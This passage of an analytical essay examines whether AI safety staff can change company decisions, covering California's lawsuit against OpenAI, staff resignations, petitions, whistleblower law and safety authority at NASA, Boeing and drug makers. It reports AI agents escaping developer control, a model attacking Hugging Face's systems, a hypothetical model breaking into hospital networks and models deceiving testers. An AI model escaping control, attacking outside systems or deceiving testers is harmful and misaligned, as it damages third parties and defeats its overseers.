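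On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

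Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, the company removed protections from its experimental models and, weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

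No court has tested these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told AP that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so.

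The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without details, because it could include failures that harmed nobody as well as attacks on real systems. A developer that watches its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. The allegation about culture is even harder to prove, because the pauses of August and September could mean either that OpenAI takes safety seriously or that it started to only after an attack.

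Another allegation matters more for the power of safety staff. Bonta says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If he is right, the company's rules supported safety staff but did not protect anyone. The most useful evidence would be a dated warning from an employee and the reply to it.

### What the record can prove

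The known decisions have some striking gaps:

| Decision | Known objection or warning | Who decided | Outside pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | None known before the test | Microsoft | None known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers' doubts | Unnamed people at OpenAI | None known before the release |
| Pause in access to a long-running model, by July 2026 | Failures seen during internal use | Unnamed people at OpenAI | None known |
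| OpenAI's training pauses, July and August 2026 | No objector named | Unnamed people at OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | A monitoring alert | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Publicity about earlier incidents |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety team's test results | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Publicity about earlier incidents; calls to slow down |
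| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | No objector named | Unnamed people at Anthropic | Its own models' break-ins |

These cases show that AI companies can delay profitable work for safety reasons, and that they sometimes go ahead despite doubts. They can't show how often safety staff win, because most objections probably never become public. When a researcher reports a flaw and an engineer quickly fixes it, outsiders usually don't hear about it. If a manager dismisses the flaw instead, outsiders won't find out unless the researcher talks or something goes wrong.

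Suppose safety staff at each of two invented companies raise 200 objections in a year. At the first company, the executives usually listen and regard this as routine, so they seldom publicise it, while disappointed staff feel free to talk. At the second, the executives seldom listen but advertise the occasions when they do, and the staff are afraid to complain:

| | Objections that succeed | Successes that become public | Objections that fail | Failures that become public |
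|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 150 | 6 (4%) | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| Second company | 50 | 6 (12%) | 150 | 6 (4%) |

Suppose safety staff at one company succeed in changing decisions three times as often as staff at another. Outsiders could still know of six successes and six failures at each company. The number of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how often staff succeed, unless one also knows how cases become public.

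Most accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic pausing their work come from the companies themselves. They have reasons to describe a pause as a careful choice, since this reassures customers and regulators. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its policy newsletter, also reports that the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, by requiring developers to monitor models during training. The request may be sincere, but the requirement would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already decided to do.

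Accounts of safety objections that failed come mostly from former employees, journalists and lawsuits, all of which have biases. People who left in anger are more likely to talk than people who lost an argument but thought the decision was reasonable. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is valuable partly because it goes against the company's interest.

### Safety staff or fear of liability?

OpenAI's lawyers also had good reasons to want the pauses. The company had attacked a stranger's computers, and a second attack would have been very hard to explain to a judge. California opened its formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes similar demands by 15 states. When the head of safety and the general counsel both recommend a pause,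 the pause alone doesn't show whose advice was decisive.

The two influences can also work together. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a company $150 million. The executives think releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion in damages and penalties. That is an expected loss of $100 million, so they release the model. Now suppose a researcher has warned them in writing. If a court would double the damages and penalties because the company knew of the danger, the expected loss rises to $200 million, and delaying becomes cheaper. The written warning changes the decision even though the executives think the model is no more dangerous than before.

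The California suit shows how this could happen. Bonta repeatedly stresses what OpenAI knew, and the complaint quotes a warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Legal risk can also have the opposite effect, because executives who fear a lawsuit may prefer that staff not write down their warnings or run tests whose results would be awkward to explain later.

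Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the influence of safety staff from fear of liability:

- **When the company stopped.** A pause that begins before any outsider knows of a problem is better evidence of staff influence, although lawyers can worry about secret problems too.
- **What the danger was.** Nobody can easily sue over a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory and harms no one. If a company stops work for that reason, liability is a weaker explanation.
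- **Where the two groups disagreed.** Safety staff might want to publish a worrying result while lawyers want to keep it private. The company's choice would show whose advice counted for more.
- **Who set the terms.** If staff asked for six weeks and stricter monitoring, and got both, they probably had real authority. If they got two weeks and a press release, they probably had less.
- **What happened once the pressure eased.** Safeguards that last after the lawsuits end are less likely to be a legal defence.

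OpenAI's pause in access to its long-running model does best on the first test. The company acted on failures it had seen internally, apparently before it knew about the Hugging Face attack. However, the model was only in limited internal use, so OpenAI gave up little by stopping. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision does fairly well on the second test because the safety team's findings came from internal testing, but OpenAI was already under investigation by then. The August and September pauses do worst on timing, since both followed serious incidents. But their terms look more like the work of technical staff. OpenAI resumed training one workload at a time as each met the new controls, which a pause meant only for show wouldn't require.

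None of this evidence shows what safety staff asked for, which is the most important missing fact. To find out, an outsider would need the dated recommendations, the legal advice and the record of who approved each restart. OpenAI has little reason to publish these, and its lawyers could keep much of the legal advice confidential even in court. But Musk's lawsuit revealed private messages and sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal that OpenAI had never volunteered. If Bonta's case goes far enough, it could reveal similar evidence about the decisions of 2026.

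## What can safety staff do when they are overruled?

Suppose the chief executive in the two-week case hears about the hospital break-in and releases the model on the 15th anyway. The researcher can resign, keep objecting or get on with her job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation one disagrees with "exit" and objecting from within "voice". Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so more likely to try objecting first.

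Hirschman argued that exit and voice affect each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose decisions affect everyone. A researcher who thinks her employer's models could cause a catastrophe will be in just as much danger after she resigns.

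### Leaving

The most consequential departure was the one that created Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who have their own vision should go and pursue it.

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an investor in AI companies argues that start-ups like Anthropic put pressure on the companies their founders left by showing that a different approach can work. There is some evidence for this, as OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. But Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and both companies now cite competition as a reason not to slow down alone. Few researchers could leave and start a rival today, because a new frontier developer would need many billions of dollars' worth of computing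 power.

Most people who leave in protest therefore go without a company to run. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is one well-known case, and these are some others:

| Who | Employer left | Work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | AI governance | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | The world was in "peril" |
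| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Alignment | Google's deal with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pre-training, the first stage of building a model | Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" |

Coxon attracted the most attention, although he wasn't a safety researcher and had been at Anthropic for only a few months. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike with earlier resignations, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

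Four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, but Amodei had already signed a letter on the same subject in July. None of these resignations is known to have stopped a release. Coxon seems to doubt that leaving or safety research will be enough. He says in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) that only political action will slow the companies down.

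### Who is left when the most worried people leave?

Suppose a safety team has ten members who rate their worry about the company's plans from 1 to 10, and each gives a different number. Their average is 5.5. Anyone at 5 or above would support delaying the next model by two months, so six would vote for a delay and four against.

The three most worried members, at 8, 9 and 10, then resign in protest. The average among the remaining seven falls to 4, and only three of them support a delay. The team now has a majority for releasing the model on time, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the chief executive asks for the team's view, it will truthfully tell him that most of his safety experts are comfortable. Outsiders could also mistake the remaining members' calm for evidence that the danger is small.

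The company could undo this effect by hiring three equally worried people, but such people may not want to work there. The example also assumes that the most worried people leave first, which isn't always true. Hirschman noticed that people may stay because things are getting worse, since each believes they can still prevent something terrible. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his public warning, and Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit despite his own warning.

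### Should a worried researcher stay?

Safety staff who stay keep their access to unreleased models and the computing power to study them. They also take part in the arguments that shape what their colleagues believe. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that they do more harm than good because safety research makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Methods for making a model follow instructions also make it a better product. A manager can also move a safety researcher to commercial work, who must then accept the move or lose her job.

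One commenter replied to Ellen's essay that the company would fill the job anyway, probably with someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. The commenter thought worried people should also take jobs building more capable models. They might see dangerous work that the company doesn't show its safety team, and colleagues would find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone employed to worry about safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen and continued to advertise jobs at the large developers.

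Ellen answered that this reasoning considers only one person's decision. He said the public would notice if safety researchers and their career advisers all refused to work with the developers. He would also prefer the companies to be left with less impressive recruits.

The argument about replacements is convincing for a single researcher, because one refusal changes very little. It would be much weaker if hundreds of people refused together, but nobody has organised that. Ellen's point about credibility applies most clearly to people who stay and keep quiet. A researcher who criticises her employer in public makes it look less responsible, although the company may seem more trustworthy if it tolerates her criticism.

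Staying can also make an objector less effective. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them argue their case at meetings but found it easy to discount, because everyone knew what they would say. A safety researcher who objects to every release could be discounted in the same way.

### Scarce skills and unvested shares

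A researcher who is hard to replace has more bargaining power. In early 2025 the investor writing for Brookings recalled a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had grown since. He thought losing staff could be fatal to an AI company. But he accepted that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, since executives control the budgets and can find other people with similar ideas. If AI systems take over more of the research, replacing people will become even easier.

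Researchers' pay also weakens their threat to leave. Employees usually receive shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually over several years, and they lose the unvested shares if they resign. If a researcher gets $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one, she keeps $1 million of them and gives up $3 million, or $15 million if the company's value has risen fivefold. The chief executive knows this and may not believe her when she threatens to leave.

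A safety employee who quits loses her unvested shares. A rival developer can offer its own shares to make up the loss, but a university or charity can't, so leaving to do independent safety work is much more expensive than moving to another developer. Shares that have already vested make leaving easier, because someone with several million dollars can afford to be unemployed.

Coxon left Anthropic before all his shares there had vested, but kept valuable shares in OpenAI. He called the OpenAI shares "blood money" in November, and after people mocked him for keeping them, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

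### Petitions from staff

Employees can make their objections harder to ignore by acting together. In early 2026, while the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter about the dispute. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that the department was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if staff didn't know where their counterparts stood.

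Before resigning over Google's deal with the Pentagon, Turner pressed his case about as fully as an employee can. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. Google made the deal anyway. It says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objects that these commitments aren't binding.

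A much larger petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, it had 1,134 signatures at launch, all from employees of leading AI companies, and 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would make it possible to slow down if that became necessary. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

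Many of the petition's signatories were hardly dissidents. They included Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee took little risk by signing a petition that the boss had signed or helped to write. Nor did the signatories ask the companies to give up anything immediately, since they agreed that no developer could realistically slow down alone. The petition is good evidence that both researchers and chief executives worry about AI, but weak evidence on whether staff can change an executive's mind.

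The petition has had modest results so far. Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. In September, however, President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, predates the petition by five days. Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, has since been rewriting it to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those requirements would address something close to the signatories' concern, but only through American law, and the signatories had asked for an international effort.

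### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who has failed to persuade the company can still warn the public after leaving. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Vox reported that the agreement also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned, and it could use that threat against former employees for as long as they held the shares.

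Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. Within days of the first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and began releasing former staff from their promises. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this reversal and say the law offered little protection. OpenAI also had a practical reason to back down, because it was competing for researchers who would one day want to leave with their shares.

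A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, accept open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against people who spoke out. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter, according to the New York Post (2024).

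The signatories also pointed out that whistleblower laws, which protect people who report wrongdoing at their organisation, mostly cover reports of illegal acts. Training a dangerous AI model may not be illegal.

### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was written partly to solve this problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act gives employees two levels of protection. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53. For example, an engineer could tell the authorities that a large developer had published misleading claims about its safeguards, ignored its own safety framework or failed to report a serious incident on time.

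Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" may also report a danger that breaks no law. This is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The AI model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

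The researcher in the two-week case would probably qualify if she worked in California. She could reasonably believe that a model able to break into hospital networks without help might kill more than 50 people. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, she could tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The company could not punish her for this or use a contract to stop her. This part of the law would not protect her if she went to a journalist.

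She could also report the danger anonymously inside the company, if it is a large developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The company would have to update her every month and share such reports with its directors at least once a quarter. This gives her a route to the board that Delaware law does not, but the directors might not read her report until two months after the release.

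It's also unclear what the attorney general would do with her warning. LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. He has more influence over OpenAI because of the promises it made to him when it restructured.

If a company dismissed a safety employee after she reported a danger, SB 53 would help her in court. She would have to show only that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played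 no part. SB 53 might not help someone in her position, because a chatbot may put children in very serious danger without being likely to injure 50 people in one incident.

The law has other gaps:

- **Contractors:** SB 53 doesn't cover them, although developers often hire outsiders to test models. Early drafts protected contractors, directors and officers too, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.
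- **Unclear coverage:** a court might decide that "covered employee" includes everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An employee can't be sure before taking the risk.
- **Attacks that people direct:** a model that carries out a cyberattack on a person's orders falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it does.
- **Small fines:** the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. Anthropic earned that much roughly every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat.

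### The EU's rules and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people, including contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers valuable because both members of a couple often work for AI companies. The directive allows people to report to their employer or to the authorities, and to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

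The EU's AI Act extends the protections of the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a researcher could report a company for failing to do so. But she would still need to point to a breach, and the directive offers little to the many safety staff who work in California or London.

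No equivalent federal law exists in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so a warning about a danger to ten people could qualify. It would also stop companies from using contracts to force whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration.

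The bill does not offer whistleblowers a share of any penalties, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers one to people who report securities fraud. A researcher with $15 million of unvested shares would be protected from retaliation but would gain no money by speaking up.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The defence bill was not final at the start of December.

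Congress could also weaken the protection that employees in California already have. The draft House package on AI would replace the state's frontier safety law with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, according to Wiblin. If either became law, employees could lose much of their protection even with California's ban on retaliation intact, because they would have fewer state rules to report violations of. Trahan's rewritten bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

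## How much authority do safety staff have in other industries?

An employee who reports a danger to California's attorney general has usually already failed to persuade their managers. Some other industries give safety staff rights that apply earlier, before a rocket flies or a medicine reaches patients. The rules range from letting staff give advice, which a manager may ignore, to requiring a particular person's signature before anything can leave the factory. The best-documented cases of ignored advice come from spaceflight, because investigators published the testimony after NASA lost two space shuttles.

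### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol tried to postpone the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger. Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. If hot gas got past both rings in a joint, it could destroy the shuttle.

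The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed what happened next. Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the used boosters, described the soot that had leaked past a seal on that flight. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F, which meant that cold could not be the whole explanation.

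At this point Thiokol had something close to a veto. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, told NASA he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

The engineers then lost the argument inside their own company. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Cal Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers.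 Kilminster went back to the call and recommended launching.

Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings kept their springiness, but they still didn't have it.

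Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

### The people who never heard the objection

Larry Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, the NASA managers responsible for the boosters, considered the question settled at their level. Shortly before midnight they phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, did not know about the engineers' objection either.

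Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had had this information. An official has an obvious reason to say that after a disaster, but Hardy's remark the night before the launch suggests that NASA would have respected an objection from Thiokol.

Boisjoly and his colleagues designed and studied rocket parts. NASA's own safety staff took no part in the decision. Nobody invited them to the teleconference, and none were on the team that made the key countdown decisions. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission reports that NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development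 of shuttle hardware.

### Pressure from a customer, or gradual acceptance?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she, too, had expected a typical case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". But when she read the original records, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it.

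In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan explained the launch by what she called the normalization of deviance. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. Because the shuttle returned safely, they came to expect such damage, and slightly worse damage then seemed only a small departure from normal. Vaughan also blamed knowledge staying in separate parts of the organisation, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book.

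The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. In the first nine shuttle flights, staff found only one damaged O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, said the data "just jumps off the page" when assembled properly, but no one had done that. In 1985 NASA formally restricted further launches after a seal in a different booster joint failed, and Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

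The two accounts partly agree, since the Rogers Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". But they suggest different lessons about authority. If managers overruled engineers who could see the danger, a veto for the engineers would have saved the crew. If the engineers had gradually come to accept the damage too, they might have used their veto too late or not at all.

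Both lessons are partly right. Thiokol's engineers would have stopped this launch, but the charts Boisjoly showed that night included his reasons for accepting continued flights in warmer weather. He also told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's view and then decide for themselves. A veto is therefore more useful against a sudden, visible change, such as a freezing night, than against a danger that grows slowly while everyone gets used to it.

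### Columbia and the third key

After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986 without giving it that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the projects they checked.

The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the damage. Managers, who regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem, asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. But the engineers needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

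The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes both accidents as results of normalised deviance. In each case, managers had required engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. Vaughan worked on the investigation, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of her theory. The board also insisted that individuals remained responsible for their actions.

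By 2003 NASA had safety representatives in the relevant meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent. It blamed their silence on their dependence on the shuttle programme for money and staff. In 2002 a task force had suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that someone outside the programme should be able to stop a launch.

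The board recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the launch restriction himself. The programme manager would still have to worry about cost and schedule, but could no longer relax a safety rule to deal with them.

The board pointed to organisations that already worked similarly. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the Air Force, and the launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much independence contributed. The Air Force and commercial customers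 may have used different rockets, and the Navy programme also had intensive training and a director who served for at least eight years.

NASA put a technical authority under its chief engineer. A group that reviewed the reforms thought this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. Seven of its members were much less satisfied and blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and weaker engineering, according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). NASA later moved the authority into its existing engineering organisations. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine.

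The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, all safely. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights. At that rate, there was about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

Aviation gives some employees more power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve American airliners but doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself, so it lets some of Boeing's employees, called unit members, approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they represent the government when they decide whether to sign, and unlike Thiokol's engineers, they can formally refuse.

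Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, described cases where Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority knew of safety concerns and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, also published by the committee, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had at times perceived undue pressure.

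In 2020 Congress responded with a law that forbids managers to interfere with unit members and lets the FAA vet the people Boeing selects. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after conducting more than 250 interviews and reading over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but they could still punish a member through pay or the ranking that decided whom to furlough first. It also found that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.

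In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The incident shows that unit members can come under pressure from colleagues, but also that they have more power than staff who only give advice, which a manager could ignore. Boeing needed the unit member's signature to deliver the aircraft, and pressing for it in this way was an offence.

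However, a fine of this size is very small for Boeing, and an employee under pressure has to think about next year's pay. The FAA could avoid the conflict by doing all the checks itself, but it would have to compete with Boeing to hire many more engineers. In the same month as the proposed fine, the FAA decided to let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some of its new aircraft.

### The Qualified Person in a medicine factory

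EU law lets a single employee, or sometimes a contractor, block the sale of any batch of medicine. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who has several years of university training in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and practical experience of testing medicines. The company may not release a batch for sale until a Qualified Person certifies that the batch complies with the law and with the medicine's official authorisation.

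The chief executive can dismiss a Qualified Person who refuses to sign, because the directive gives no special protection against dismissal. But the company would still need another Qualified Person to sign. National authorities can discipline a Qualified Person who certifies a batch improperly, and may suspend that person while they investigate, so the replacement also has a strong personal reason to refuse. At Thiokol, by contrast, Kilminster could sign the launch recommendation after the engineers had objected.

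The medicine's authorisation sets specific limits for the Qualified Person to enforce. Suppose it requires each tablet to contain between 475 and 525 milligrams of the active ingredient, and the tablets in one batch contain 540. The head of sales may believe, perhaps correctly, that the extra 15 milligrams would hurt nobody. The Qualified Person doesn't have to prove otherwise, because the batch is outside the permitted range. Anyone who wants a wider range has to ask the regulator to change the authorisation.

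But the system can miss a danger that the authorisation doesn't mention. In 2018 regulators discovered that some supplies of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. The impurity came from a change a Chinese manufacturer had made to its production process several years earlier. Qualified Persons had presumably certified the affected batches sold in Europe, as the law required. The routine tests did not cover NDMA because nobody had expected it.

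The hospital break-in in the two-week case is a similar danger, because the company's standard tests had not looked for it.

### Quality staff at nuclear plants

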